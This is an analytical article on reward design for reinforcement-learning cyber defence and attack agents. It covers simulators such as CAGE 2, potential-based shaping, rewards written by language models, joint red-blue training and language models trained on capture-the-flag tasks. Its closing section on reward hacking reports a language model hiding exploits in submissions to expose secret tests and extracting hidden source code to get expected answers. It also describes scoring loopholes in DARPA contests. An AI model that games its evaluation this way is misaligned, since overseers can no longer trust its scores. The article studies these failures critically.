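The size of the rewards may partly explain why the dense ones did worse. In theory, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best in exercises of fixed length, but Bates and colleagues found that it badly disrupted learning in the standard PPO code. In that code, the policy and the critic share a single limit on the size of each update, so large errors in the critic's estimates leave less room for the policy to improve. With separate networks and limits, adding a constant mattered much less. The dense rewards produced average returns of several hundred points below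 zero, so they could have suffered from a similar problem, but the researchers tested separate networks and limits only on versions of the sparse positive reward. Size can't be the full explanation, because the two winning rewards also beat the dense ones under DQN, which estimates the value of each action instead of adjusting a policy directly.

The sparse negative reward gave blue almost nothing to learn from, because it penalised blue only when red held every node. That hardly ever happened, and it becomes rarer as the defence improves. When red moved first, blue agents trained with this reward lost almost no points, with an average return of 0.0, even though red compromised an average of 9.3 nodes.

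Penalising actions made little difference to the average score, which was 6.21 with penalties and 6.29 without, but it reduced restores from 88 to 81 per 100 steps when red moved first. Bates and colleagues also report that, in some settings, agents trained with sparse rewards used Restore sparingly without any penalty. But when red moved first in Yawning Titan, both winning rewards produced agents that restored a node in all 100 steps, which would make the network unusable for a business.

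### MiniCAGE and the claim of lower risk

The differences in MiniCAGE are much smaller. Defenders trained with the sparse positive reward averaged 1.29 compromised nodes (95% confidence interval 1.24 to 1.34), and those trained with the standard CAGE 2 reward averaged 1.41 (1.31 to 1.51), a gap of about 0.12 nodes in a network of 13 hosts. The interval for the sparse positive-negative reward, 1.23 to 1.48, overlaps most of the interval for the standard reward.

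Bates and colleagues conclude that sparse rewards produce lower-risk policies. The Yawning Titan results support this, since the two winning rewards also had the best worst-case scores, but the MiniCAGE results don't. In the worst 5% of MiniCAGE cases, agents had 3.11 compromised nodes when trained with the sparse positive reward and 2.93 with the sparse positive-negative reward, compared with 2.02 with the standard reward. The result was similar with DQN.

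Disruption of the operational server, the outcome that CAGE 2 penalises most heavily, also became more common. It rose from 0.03 times per episode with the standard reward to 0.28 with sparse positive. Bates and colleagues call this "slightly elevated", which may understate a roughly ninefold increase. With sparse positive-negative, which explicitly penalises disruption, it happened 2.56 times per episode.

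In their favour, the sparse positive agents kept red away from important machines most of the time. Red gained full control of an enterprise host 1.3 times per episode against them, compared with 21.8 times under the standard reward. For the operational server, the figures were 0.33 and 8.12. More than 90% of red's successes against the sparse positive agents were on user hosts.

The two rewards produced different defences. Agents trained with the standard reward repeatedly let red onto the operational server but nearly always removed it before it could do damage. Agents trained with the sparse positive reward rarely let red onto the server, but disruptions were almost as frequent as takeovers (0.28 against 0.33). One takeover can lead to several disruptions, so the ratio between these figures isn't red's success rate. One plausible explanation for the high ratio is that these agents encountered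 red on the server too rarely to learn how to respond.

The agents' use of Restore matched the pattern expected from the reward weights. Agents trained with the standard reward, which penalises Restore, used it about 86 times per episode, 57 of them on enterprise hosts and only 16 on user hosts. Sparse positive agents, which faced no such penalty, used it less often, 66 times per episode, and almost always on user hosts.

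The weights alone don't explain this, because these agents were weak by CAGE 2 standards. With the standard reward they averaged −0.99 points per step, or about −99 per episode. The leading entries in the original competition scored between about −11 and −14 against the same attacker over the same number of steps, and the lowest-scoring entry in the organisers' table scored between −51 and −57. Each Restore deducts a point, so the leading agents can't have averaged more than about 14 Restores per episode. They relied on decoys, or on finding red early and using Remove, which carries no penalty.

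Part of the gap arises because competitors tuned their agents and submitted their best ones, while Bates and colleagues used mostly default settings and averaged over 25 runs. Their method compares rewards fairly, but only among agents that play far below the known standard. The sparse positive agents did worse still under the CAGE 2 formula, averaging −1.37 per step, although their median of −0.97 was better than the standard agents' −1.09. Bates and colleagues suggest that more tuning might fix the bad cases, but nobody knows yet whether it would change the ranking.

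### Turn order

The order in which the simulator processes actions can matter as much as the reward. Blue can repair damage within the same step if it moves second, or place a decoy before red attacks if it moves first.

In Yawning Titan, agents trained with the same sparse positive reward learned different defences depending on which side moved first. With red first, they restored a node in every step. With blue first, they placed decoys in 99 steps out of 100 and rarely restored a node. Their average score was 0.90 in one case and 0.27 in the other. In the 50-node network with blue first, 23 of the 25 agents allowed no compromises, and the other two averaged about 17 compromised nodes each.

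In the "random" order, the simulator alternates between red-then-blue and blue-then-red steps, and chooses only the first step's order at random. Red therefore sometimes acts twice before blue can respond. Blue agents did much worse under this order with all five rewards. In the 50-node network, they averaged 27 compromised nodes with the sparse positive reward, 18 with sparse positive-negative and 32 with dense negative.

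Some of this drop reflects a harder problem rather than a worse agent. In the 10-node network without decoys, the best score any agent achieved was 1.34 in random order and 0.90 in either fixed order.

Bates and colleagues tested every agent under the turn order it had trained with, so their results compare three training environments but don't show how an agent performs under an unfamiliar order. McFadden and colleagues provide better evidence on that. They changed the order after training, and a defender performed much worse. Bates and colleagues do recommend random order as the default for evaluation.

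### Dense feedback that leaves the best policy unchanged

There is a way to add frequent feedback without adding new exchange rates. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced it in 1999, and it is called potential-based reward shaping. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which says roughly how good the situation is for blue. When the network moves from state s to state s′, blue receives its normal reward plus

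F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Blue gains points when the situation improves and loses them when it gets worse. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a short proof that this doesn't change which policy is best. Over an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The starting state doesn't depend on blue's policy. If the final term is zero as well, shaping adds the same amount to the return of every policy from a given starting state, so the best one stays the best. This holds whatever red does, including when red is learning.

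Take a network with three states, and let γ = 0.9:

- **Clean:** red controls nothing, with Φ = 0.
- **Foothold:** red controls a laptop, with Φ = −5.
- **Breach:** red controls the server, with Φ = −10.

The exercise starts in the foothold state and lasts two steps. Blue loses 1 point if it restores the laptop, which makes the network clean. If blue waits, red takes the server in the first step, and blue loses 10 points in the second. The potential after the final step is zero.

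| | Restore | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1, normal reward | −1 | 0 |
| Step 1, shaping | 0.9 × 0 + 5 = +5 | 0.9 × (−10) + 5 = −4 |
| Step 2, normal reward | 0 | −10 |
| Step 2, shaping | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 + 10 = +10 |
| Return without shaping | −1 | −9 |
| Return with shaping | +4 | −4 |

Restoring is better by 8 points with or without shaping, but shaping makes the whole difference appear on the first step. Without shaping, blue loses 1 point on that step if it restores and nothing if it waits, so the immediate feedback favours the wrong choice. With shaping, it gets +4 for restoring and −4 for waiting. In a real intrusion, the difference could take a hundred steps to appear without shaping, so the early signal would help much more.

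A plain bonus of 5 points for removing red would allow reward hacking, because blue could repeatedly let red in and remove it to collect the bonus again. With potential-based shaping, blue loses 4.5 points when the state goes from clean to foothold and gains 5 points when it goes back one step later. Discounting reduces those 5 points to 4.5, so blue gains nothing from the round trip.

The final term causes problems in practice. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) states the original guarantee for problems that never end or that end in an absorbing state, which the system can't leave. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that the potential must be zero in every terminal state. CAGE 2 has no such state and stops after a set number of steps. After 100 steps with γ = 0.99, about 37% of the last state's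 potential would remain in the return.

A nonzero potential at the end of an episode can change the best policy. If restoring the laptop in the example carried a penalty of 12 points instead of 1, waiting would be better, with a return of −9 against −12. But if the designer forgot to set the potential to zero at the end, the shaped returns would be −12.1 for waiting and −7 for restoring, so blue would wrongly learn to restore. The designer can prevent this by making the potential depend on time as well as on the state, which keeps the guarantee, and setting it to zero at the last step.

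The guarantee also doesn't cover how fast an agent learns, which depends on the potential. A poor potential can slow training. Some designers adjust the guidance during training as the agent improves. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, compares twelve families of such methods and finds that it is still unclear how the speed of these adjustments relates to the stability of learning.

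None of the dense rewards that Bates and colleagues tested works this way. They penalise blue at every step that a node stays compromised, and those penalties don't cancel out. The experiments therefore show that these dense rewards taught agents badly, not that frequent feedback is harmful. An obvious candidate for CAGE 2 would penalise blue only for disruption of the operational server, and add a shaping term based on a potential that falls as red gets closer to that server. On its own, the penalty is the sparse negative reward, which did worst in both gyms because blue learned so little from it, and shaping is meant to solve that problem.

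Bates and colleagues call it an open question whether anyone can construct a suitable potential when blue sees only part of the network. In a simulator this looks manageable, since the program can calculate Φ from the true state, and the sum cancels regardless of what blue can see. The signal would be harder for blue to learn from, though, because two situations that look the same to it could have different potentials. On a live network, Φ can't be calculated this way because nobody knows the true state.

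### Rewards written by a language model

All of this takes expert time, so some researchers have tried giving the job to a language model. Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*. They gave it a description of the Cyberwheel simulator and a file of rewards written by human experts, told it to act as an expert in cyber operations, and asked how to make the blue agent more "proactive".

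Blue defended a network of 15 hosts and had only three actions: place a decoy, remove a decoy, or do nothing. The expert reward subtracted 20 points for placing a decoy and nothing for waiting. The model's first answer gave blue 20 points per decoy and subtracted 5 for doing nothing. The researchers, who were still checking the numbers, corrected the request to ask for a version that still penalised decoys, and the model set the penalty at 5 points.

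Blue also lost points when red succeeded against real machines and gained points when red attacked a decoy. A separate table set these amounts, and the researchers asked the model for "stealthy" and "aggressive" versions of it too. Combining three sets of blue rewards with three sets of red ones gave nine pairings. The researchers trained blue with PPO on each pairing and tested the result in 50 episodes of 100 steps.

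They measured success by how long red took to do its first damage, which is a good choice because it doesn't depend on the reward. The table shows the number of steps that red needed in at least 95% of episodes, so a higher number is better for blue.

| Red reward table | Expert blue reward | Model's first version (pays for decoys) | Model's second version (charges for decoys) |
|---|---|---|---|
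| Expert | 15 | 11 | 11 |
| "Stealthy" | 13 | 13 | 18 |
| "Aggressive" | 10 | 12 | 15 |

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that rewards written by a language model can produce effective defences. They suggest using the expert-reward agent against an ordinary attacker and switching to the model's second version against a stealthy or aggressive one.

The experiment doesn't support that advice, because there was only one attacker. As the researchers point out, red followed the same script in all nine pairings. "Stealthy" and "aggressive" describe only the numbers in blue's reward during training, so blue has no change in red's behaviour to detect and no reason to switch. All nine agents were given the same test, so the natural conclusion is to use the one that scored 18 every time. Of the eight pairings that used the model's numbers, one beat the all-expert pairing, one tied with it and six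 did worse.

Even the win, a difference of three steps, could easily come from chance. Each figure in the table depends on the two or three episodes, out of 50, in which red was fastest, and the paper reports only one trained agent per pairing.

The model's two versions show that rewarding the defender for an action can make it take that action more often without improving the defence. With the aggressive table, blue used 39.5% of its actions on decoys when it earned points for them, and 22.4% when it lost points for them. Yet red did its first damage sooner against the agent that used more decoys, after 12 steps instead of 15.

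The model wrote each reward without data on how the resulting agent behaved. Mukherjee and colleagues propose a loop in which the model would revise the reward values after each round of training. The loop would need a measure separate from the reward, such as time to first damage, because a rise in return from 200 to 300 after the reward changed wouldn't show that the defence had improved.

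## Setting the attacker's reward

A red agent's reward is easier to write than a blue agent's, because red can have a single goal, such as taking over one server, while blue has to weigh security against disruption. But red's reward is often harder to learn from, since an untrained attacker rarely gets near the goal.

### What to pay for

The simplest option is to reward red for reaching its target. *Towards Autonomous Cyber Operation Agents* (Li, El Rami and colleagues, 2023) did this in CyGIL, a Canadian defence gym that runs real attack tools on virtual machines and can build a faster simulation from the recorded data. Red started with malware on one machine and had to reach the domain controller, the server that manages accounts for the whole network. Red lost 1 point for each action and gained 100 for reaching the domain controller. The exercise ended when red reached it or after 80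 actions. Intermediate results earned no points, so an attack that succeeded in n actions returned 100 − n and a failed one returned −80. This gave red a reason to find a short route.

A penalty for each action doesn't make red stealthy, though. By default, the attack tool carried out each action red chose by issuing commands on every machine red controlled, against every suitable target, and red still lost only 1 point in total. Li and colleagues consider this realistic for what they call a "smashing" attack, in which red spreads as far as it can before anyone stops it. They were also testing a stealthier version that picks one target at a time, which requires red to observe more about individual hosts.

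Changing only the reward can produce quite different attackers. Miles, in *AI vs. AI*, a research poster on autonomous defence, lists five strategies that researchers developed with the telecoms company BT's offensive security team and wrote as reward functions:

- reach the target in the least time
- reach it by the shortest path
- reach it by the stealthiest path
- stay in the network unnoticed
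- take over as many machines as possible

The agents all had the same three kinds of action: find other devices, inspect a device, and exploit it. The agent with the least-time reward learned to find and take over its target in networks of 10 nodes. A blue agent that trains against all five attackers faces more varied attacks than it would against the B-line and Meander scripts.

Stealth is the hardest of these to score because the gym needs a model of how defenders detect attacks, and red will learn to evade that model, which may not detect the same things a real defender would. If the penalty for being detected is too large, red's best policy is to do nothing. For example, if an attack is worth 100 points and succeeds 30% of the time, and blue detects it half the time, red's expected gain is 30 points and its expected loss is half the penalty, so any penalty above 60 points is too large.

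Rewarding each stage of an intrusion gives red earlier feedback, but it can also draw red away from the goal. If five laptops are worth 10 points each and the server 40, red scores more by ignoring the server in any exercise too short to capture both the laptops and the server. Potential-based shaping avoids this. Another solution is to train on a single stage. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) trains a language model only on privilege escalation, where the agent already has an ordinary account on a Linux machine and must gain full administrator ("root") access. The environment can check for root access directly, so this reward is as clear as one for capturing a flag, and red starts much closer to earning it.

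Designers also have to decide whether to penalise red for choosing impossible actions. Kunz, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents*, tested this on an undefended network of 10 machines, using A2C, a policy-gradient method related to PPO. Many of the actions red can choose in CyberBattleSim are impossible, such as connecting with credentials it doesn't have, and the researchers' software replaced each one with a random valid action. Red scored 359 when an impossible choice earned 0, and 283 when it earned whatever the replacement action earned. When an impossible choice lost red 1 point, red scored 0. It had learned to use only actions that were certain to be valid, and it never tried to connect to another machine.

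The paper gives one score per setting, so the gap between 283 and 359 may be chance, but the drop to 0 is hard to explain that way. CyGIL's penalty doesn't create the same problem, because it is the same for every action and red can't save points by choosing harmless ones.

### When the two rewards should sum to zero

In a zero-sum exercise, red gains exactly what blue loses, so designers need only one reward function and can measure exploitability against a single value. This works when both sides care only about the same outcome, such as whether red copies a particular file before time runs out.

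A zero-sum reward works badly when blue has duties that don't matter to red. Suppose red wants to steal data worth 10 points, and an attempt succeeds 30% of the time, for an expected gain of 3. Red can also set off a false alarm that makes blue restore a healthy server, which loses blue 4 points. In a zero-sum game red gains those 4 points, so it learns to cause false alarms instead of stealing, and blue gets very little practice against theft. If the attacker's aim is sabotage, those points belong in red's reward, because provoking an expensive response is a way to disrupt a business.

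Kunz and colleagues gave blue the negative of red's reward at each step, plus a penalty of 5,000 if it let the network's availability fall below 60%. They sensibly did not give red a matching reward for that penalty. When both sides acted at random, blue broke the limit after 140 steps on average, and by then red had earned only 61 points by attacking. A red agent trained alone on an undefended network earned about 320 in a full exercise. If red had also received the 5,000 points, blue's mistakes would have added far more to red's reward than red's own actions.

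If red and blue have separate rewards that don't sum to zero, the game can have several equilibria that give blue different returns, so there may be no single value to compare a defender with.

### When one side is much stronger

If red loses every exercise whatever it does, it has no good returns to learn from. PPO's critic learns to predict a return near zero, which matches the actual return, so the advantage of every action is also near zero.

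As the gap between the sides widens, red's reward gradually varies less, which leaves red less to learn from. If red gets 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and wins with probability p, the variance of its reward is p(1 − p). That is 0.25 when the sides are even and about 0.01, roughly 25 times less, when red wins 1% of the time.

The stronger side stops learning too. Kunz and colleagues note that their blue agent receives a high reward "for nothing" if red attacks badly. Its score is then close to zero, the maximum, although it may have learned very little about defence.

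### Joint training in CyberBattleSim

Kunz and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained both sides together. CyberBattleSim already had a trainable attacker, and they added a blue agent that could reimage machines, block or allow traffic, and stop or start services. They trained the agents for 300,000 steps, in exercises of at most 2,000 steps each.

In the first version, an exercise ended as soon as blue broke the availability limit. The trained red agent scored 6 points in 2,000 steps. Blue's defence did not explain this low score, because red still scored 6 when the researchers removed the defender. A random attacker had earned about ten times as much in 140 steps.

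Their explanation is that blue kept breaking the limit early in training, so red had to start again before it could get far into the network. By the time blue had learned to respect the limit, it could also lock red out. Blue's ability to lock red out matters more than it seems to, because the random attacker's score shows that points were available even in short exercises.

The fix was to keep the 5,000-point penalty but let the exercise continue. Red then scored 96 against the blue agent it had trained with. The table shows red's average score over about 25 test exercises, with 95% confidence intervals. "Trained alone" means red learned on an undefended network.

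| Red agent | No defender | Blue trained against a random red | Blue trained jointly with red |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C, trained alone | 320.6 ± 34.1 | 127.1 ± 52.1 | 98.5 ± 22.6 |
| PPO, trained alone | 320.2 ± 31.5 | n/a | 137.8 ± 51.7 |
| PPO, trained jointly with blue | 117.9 ± 11.6 | n/a | 96.4 ± 17.4 |

Both trained defenders were clearly much better than none. Kunz and colleagues also conclude that blue gains from training with a competent attacker, because the A2C attacker scored 98.5 against the jointly trained blue and 127.1 against the blue trained only against random attacks. This is plausible, but the scores don't establish it, because the 29-point difference has an interval from about −28 to 85 if we treat the two sets of exercises as independent. That interval covers variation between test exercises but not between training runs.

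Red showed no comparable gain. Against the jointly trained blue agent, the red agent that had trained with it scored 96, and the red agent that had trained without a defender scored 138. This difference could also be due to chance. The researchers suspect that blue had a built-in advantage because it could see which machines red controlled and red had to take one of a few routes through the network.

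It is unclear how much joint training harmed the red agent, because the paper gives two scores for the jointly trained agent on an undefended network. One is 117.9, as in the table. The other is 309.7, which would make the agent about as good as a red agent trained alone.

Later work trained successive generations of agents instead of one pair. Miles reports on a method from BAE Systems that combines several blue agents in a weighted mixture. The method measures how much red gains by switching from its current attacks to the best ones it can find against that mixture. This gain fell from 39.52 to −12.50 in CAGE 2, and from 0.01938 to 0.0036 in PrimAITE, another simulator.

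Red could always have kept its current attacks and gained exactly 0, so −12.50 means that the search for a better attacker failed to find even one as good as the current one. The poster instead interprets the negative number as red being unable to win. The result is encouraging for blue, but a stronger search might find an attack that works. *GPT-Red* has since applied joint training to language models too.

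### Comparing attempts in a group

For language models trained with GRPO, it is possible to calculate how often learning stalls. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard formula for the advantage of attempt i in a group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a task, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If one attempt succeeds, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the success gets an advantage of 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If four succeed, the advantages are 1 and −1. A rare success therefore gets more weight, but the model still learns nothing when all eight attempts get the same reward.

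If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all eight end alike is

p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸

| Success rate p | Chance that all eight attempts end alike |
|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 5% | 66% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 25% | 10% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 99% | 92% |

At a 1% success rate, the model needs about 13 groups on average, or just over 100 attempts, to get one it can learn from. The table is symmetrical, so a task the model nearly always solves is as useless for training as one it nearly always fails. In a red-blue loop, p also depends on the opponent. A blue agent that improves quickly can push red from the middle of the table to the top, where red rarely succeeds.

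Larger groups help, but they are resource-intensive. At a 1% success rate, a group needs 69 attempts to bring the chance of identical outcomes down to one half, and each attempt may be a long series of commands on a machine that then has to be reset. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) covers 81 papers and identifies rare successes and resource-intensive resets as the main remaining bottleneck for this kind of training. Raising p before reinforcement learning begins takes fewer resources. *unix-ctf* (2026) compares a model that starts GRPO directly with one that first gets brief supervised training on the required format.

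Designers can also give partial credit. *Mastermind* trains a model to reproduce known software vulnerabilities and rewards it for milestones along the way, so that attempts that all fail can still have different scores. However, because the formula divides by the standard deviation, a minor reward affects training as much as a full one when it is the only reward that varies within a group. If all eight attempts fail but two reach a milestone worth 0.3, those two get an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58, the same values as if the two had earned a full point for solving the task.

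### Language models trained on capture-the-flag tasks

This probably explains a problem in *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with a reward of 1.0 for the correct flag, 0.5 for code that ran without errors, 0.2 for a valid tool call and 0.1 for an answer in the right format. On hard puzzles the model almost never found the flag, and it learned good formatting and syntax instead. They therefore trained it only on easy puzzles, with eight attempts at each of four puzzles per update.

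The average reward rose from about 0.6 to 0.9 during training. The share of attempts that found the flag rose from 10% to 30%, which added 0.20 to the average reward. More reliable code and better formatting added about another 0.12, so over a third of the improvement did not come from finding more flags.

After training without hints, the model solved 88% of the test puzzles in at least one of eight attempts, but only 24% in at least five of the eight, so it was not reliable on most of them. If every puzzle were equally hard, a success rate of 23% per attempt would be enough to produce the 88% figure. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because the paper reports 35% for the untrained model in one place and 10% in another. The 10% figure comes from puzzles of all difficulties, while the text describes the results after training as coming from the easy ones.

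The researchers also tested the models on 120 tasks from picoCTF, a student competition covering several areas of security. The model trained without hints gained about 1 percentage point, reaching 8%, while a model trained with hints gained 11 points, reaching 18%. This was a hard test of transfer because most of the tasks came with files that the agent couldn't process efficiently.

In *Pentest-R1*, Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained another model with 8 billion parameters in two stages. In the first, it read parts of more than 500 published walkthroughs of hacking exercises and earned points when its next command matched the expert's. In the second, it trained on InterCode-CTF, a set of puzzles in which the model runs commands and sees the results. It earned 1.0 for a correct flag and 0.1 for a valid command that ran successfully, and lost 0.1 for a failed command and 0.2 for ending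 on a wrong flag.

The table shows how many tasks each version solved in at least one of three attempts, on two benchmarks outside the training set. AutoPenBench contains penetration-testing tasks and Cybench contains professional-level capture-the-flag tasks.

| Training | AutoPenBench (33 tasks) | Cybench (40 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 |
| Supervised training on walkthroughs | 1 | 3 |
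| GRPO on walkthroughs only | 3 | 5 |
| GRPO on puzzles only | 3 | 4 |
| GRPO on both | 8 | 6 |

The improvement on AutoPenBench, from 3.0% to 24.2%, is substantial for such a small model. The increase on Cybench, from 7.5% to 15.0%, is three more tasks and could easily be luck. Doing both stages seems to work better than doing either alone, though the evidence is mostly five tasks on AutoPenBench.

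Kong and colleagues' reward is also larger for slower successes. A flag on the second turn returns 1.1 if the first command worked, while a flag on the eighth returns up to 1.7. CyGIL does the opposite and penalises each action. There is no sign that Kong and colleagues' reward slowed the model, which used 31% fewer tokens on Cybench after training than before, but a designer who wanted speed would still do better to remove the incentive.

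He and colleagues argue that training on verifiable outcomes lets agents discover attack strategies that no human demonstration contains. To test this, someone would have to read the successful attempts and compare them with what human testers already do, because success rates like these can't show whether a strategy is new.

A simpler alternative is to collect successful attempts and fine-tune a model to imitate them. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) did this with 486 successful runs on 274 challenges, using at most two runs per challenge so that easy ones wouldn't dominate. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) reports that this improved performance by up to 11.6 percentage points, but objects that the flag was the only check on those runs. Nobody examined how the agent had found the flag, so a run that used a lucky shortcut would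 have become training data just like a real attack.

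## How agents score well without doing the job

Reward hacking means raising the score in ways that don't serve the purpose it is meant to represent. Hicks and colleagues describe the defensive version as maximising rewards without producing a valid defensive policy. The learning algorithm is still working as designed when this happens, because it is built only to find a policy with a high return.

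### What counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking is easy to confuse with overfitting or with a legitimate strategy that nobody expected. A useful test is whether the network's owner would be happy to see exactly how the agent earned its score. If so, the strategy is legitimate, however odd it looks; if not, the agent was reward hacking. An agent that does the job properly in its training exercises but fails on a new network has overfitted.

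An unexpected tactic can be legitimate, as one team showed in the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In the 2016 final, seven programs attacked each other's software and patched their own without human help. In *House Rules*, Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018) explain how they designed the scoring and how the teams responded to it. One team planted an obvious flaw in most of its patched programs. Rivals' analysis tools could find and exploit the flaw, but attacks could not reach it on the contest's hardware, so several rivals wasted attacks on it. Decoys are a normal part of network defence, so this was a good tactic rather than a way of gaming the score.

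Other cases are harder to classify. McFadden and colleagues use the illustration of a defender that locks every account because its rewards are misaligned, though no one reports having trained such an agent. Locking every account is clearly reward hacking if staff need to log in and the score doesn't account for that. But an administrator facing a destructive attack might be right to lock every account for an hour.

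In a similar hypothetical case, a defender permanently isolates an attacked server. Cutting off a compromised machine is standard practice, but it becomes reward hacking if the exercise ends before anyone needs the server back, because blue then gets the security benefit without any penalty for the outage. If the server was a spare test machine, leaving it offline may be sensible.

When red exploits a simulator bug, such as a coding mistake that lets it through a simulated firewall, it has discovered a real attack only if a real firewall has the same flaw. Running the attack against the real software would show whether it does. If the flaw exists only in the simulator, red has learned nothing about attacking networks. This resembles overfitting, because the policy fails outside the simulator, but here red never learned a real attack.

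The hardest case is a patch that removes the vulnerable feature. AIxCC (2025), the official scoring guide for DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge, gives the example of a program that releases the same piece of memory twice. Deleting every instruction that releases memory fixes the flaw, but leaves the program unable to release any. The guide calls this a "Superman defense" and forbids it. However, maintainers do sometimes retire an old feature instead of repairing it, and whether that is acceptable depends on who still uses it, which a test suite only partly captures.

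Nobody knows how common reward hacking is in trained security agents. McFadden and colleagues found faulty modelling in about a third of the papers they reviewed, but most of those faults concerned states and transitions rather than rewards.

### Where the score is weak

Most ways for an agent to earn an undeserved score rely on one of four weaknesses: an outcome that nobody measures, a penalty set too high or too low, a referee that the agent can influence, or a rule that nobody enforces. Much of the security evidence comes from competitions in which people wrote the strategies, so it shows which scoring rules can be gamed but not which tricks a learning agent would find by itself.

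The clearest measured example of a reward that leaves out an outcome is the defender that restored a node in all 100 steps of an exercise, because its reward ignored the disruption this caused. Hicks and colleagues warn that blue may also learn a defence that badly disrupts normal traffic if the simulator has no ordinary users, though they give no experiment showing this.

The Cyber Grand Challenge's scoring was flawed because it did not penalise teams for launching attacks. Each team could also attack each rival's copy of a service up to ten times per round, so a few teams sent generic attacks whenever they had no working one. One team's generic attack guessed at a secret value, and it guessed correctly once.

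Price and colleagues wanted teams to repair the flaw itself instead of wrapping the whole program in generic protection, so they penalised patches that used more memory or processor time than the original. Because the programs were so small that a tiny increase could ruin a score, the organisers padded each one with an embedded PDF and a pointless calculation over it. Teams could delete the padding and use the freed memory and processor time for generic protection. Many patched programs used fewer resources than the originals.

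An agent can influence the referee when its actions affect the measurement. After scoring, one team's attacks put the rival's machine into an infinite loop, which could slow the rival's other services and lower its availability score. Nobody measured the effect. The organisers had also worried that a team might enter the qualifying round under several false names and submit attacks that only its main entry could block. They changed the scoring formula to remove the advantage, so the scheme stayed hypothetical.

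Language models have also done this more recently. METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests, thereby attacking the scoring system. In another task, the model broke a rule that the environment did not enforce by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

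The rule that a patch must fix the flaw can also go unenforced. A patch is usually judged to work if an input that used to crash the program no longer does. Team Atlanta, a finalist in the AI Cyber Challenge, points out that a patch to a Java program can pass this check without fixing the flaw, by catching every error at the entry point and letting the program continue. Team Atlanta says its agents avoid such patches, so this example is also only an illustration.

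### When doing nothing pays

In the Cyber Grand Challenge, a team's score for one service in one round was

Score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

The availability score ran from 0 to 1 and measured whether the service still worked and how many resources it used. The security score was 2 if no rival broke into the service that round, and 1 otherwise. The evaluation score was 1 plus the share of rivals the team broke into.

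The qualifying round scored security more strictly. The organisers tested each patched program against attacks they had written, and a program that blocked none of them scored zero for security. They dropped these reference attacks in the final because they expected patches to change the programs so much that the attacks would stop working. The table gives Price and colleagues' worked examples without the factor of 100, and for the final these assume a single rival that does nothing.

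| Strategy | Qualifying round | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 2 |
| Patch only | 2 | 2 |
| Attack only | 0 | 4 |
| Patch and attack | 4 | 4 |

In the final, a perfect patch earned nothing extra unless somebody would otherwise have attacked. A team that replaced a program also scored zero for that service for one round, a rule that was meant to stop teams from replacing programs constantly.

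Suppose a service has n rounds left and, without a patch, rivals would break into it in k of them. Leaving it alone earns 200n − 100k points, while a perfect patch earns 200(n − 1). Patching therefore scores higher only if k is at least 3. If the patch reduces availability to 95% and the service has 17 rounds left, which was about the average, k must be at least 4.

In DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, teams proved only 20 of the 82 services vulnerable. Using the contest's published data, fuzyll (2016) calculated in the blog post *the only winning move* that a system that did nothing would have scored 258,500 points and won the $750,000 third prize. The winner, Mayhem, scored 270,042 and was idle for roughly the last 30 rounds.

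In the same data, patching could add little to the score. An idle system would have scored 284,400 with no successful attacks, and attacks would have reduced that by only 25,900, to 258,500. Immediately patching all 82 services would have lost 16,400 points in downtime. Even if every patch was perfect, the total would have been about 268,000, less than 4% better than doing nothing. An average availability loss of about 3.5% would have cancelled the gain.

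Patching only after an attack would have scored much better than patching in advance. A system that perfectly patched each of the 20 vulnerable services one round after the first successful attack on it would have scored about 278,000 and won without attacking anyone. Price and colleagues also thought that patching in response to attacks would have scored higher.

These totals are rough. fuzyll notes that some attacks that would have worked on an idle system may have failed only because every rival had already patched. fuzyll also thinks the design was sound and that the result mostly shows how weak the systems were, but that seems too generous if the design is used for training. A blue agent rewarded this way would learn to leave most flaws unpatched, because the score covers only the flaws that current attackers can find. This would leave it badly exposed to a better attacker.

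### When a doubtful patch pays

The AI Cyber Challenge, which held its final in 2025, had no combat between teams. Seven systems searched real open-source software for flaws and submitted fixes. Its formula for each challenge was

Score = AM × (proofs + patches + assessments + bundles)

AM = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

where AM is an accuracy multiplier and r is the share of a system's submissions that were accurate. A proof is an input that reproducibly crashes the program, and it was worth up to 2 points. A patch was worth up to 6, and correctly judging whether another tool's bug report was true was worth up to 1. These values fell steadily to half by the deadline. A bundle links submissions that concern the same flaw.

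Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* that the organisers wanted to discourage spam without discouraging experiments. The penalty for wrong submissions is mild. A system that is right half the time loses 6% of its points, and one that is right 40% of the time loses 13%.

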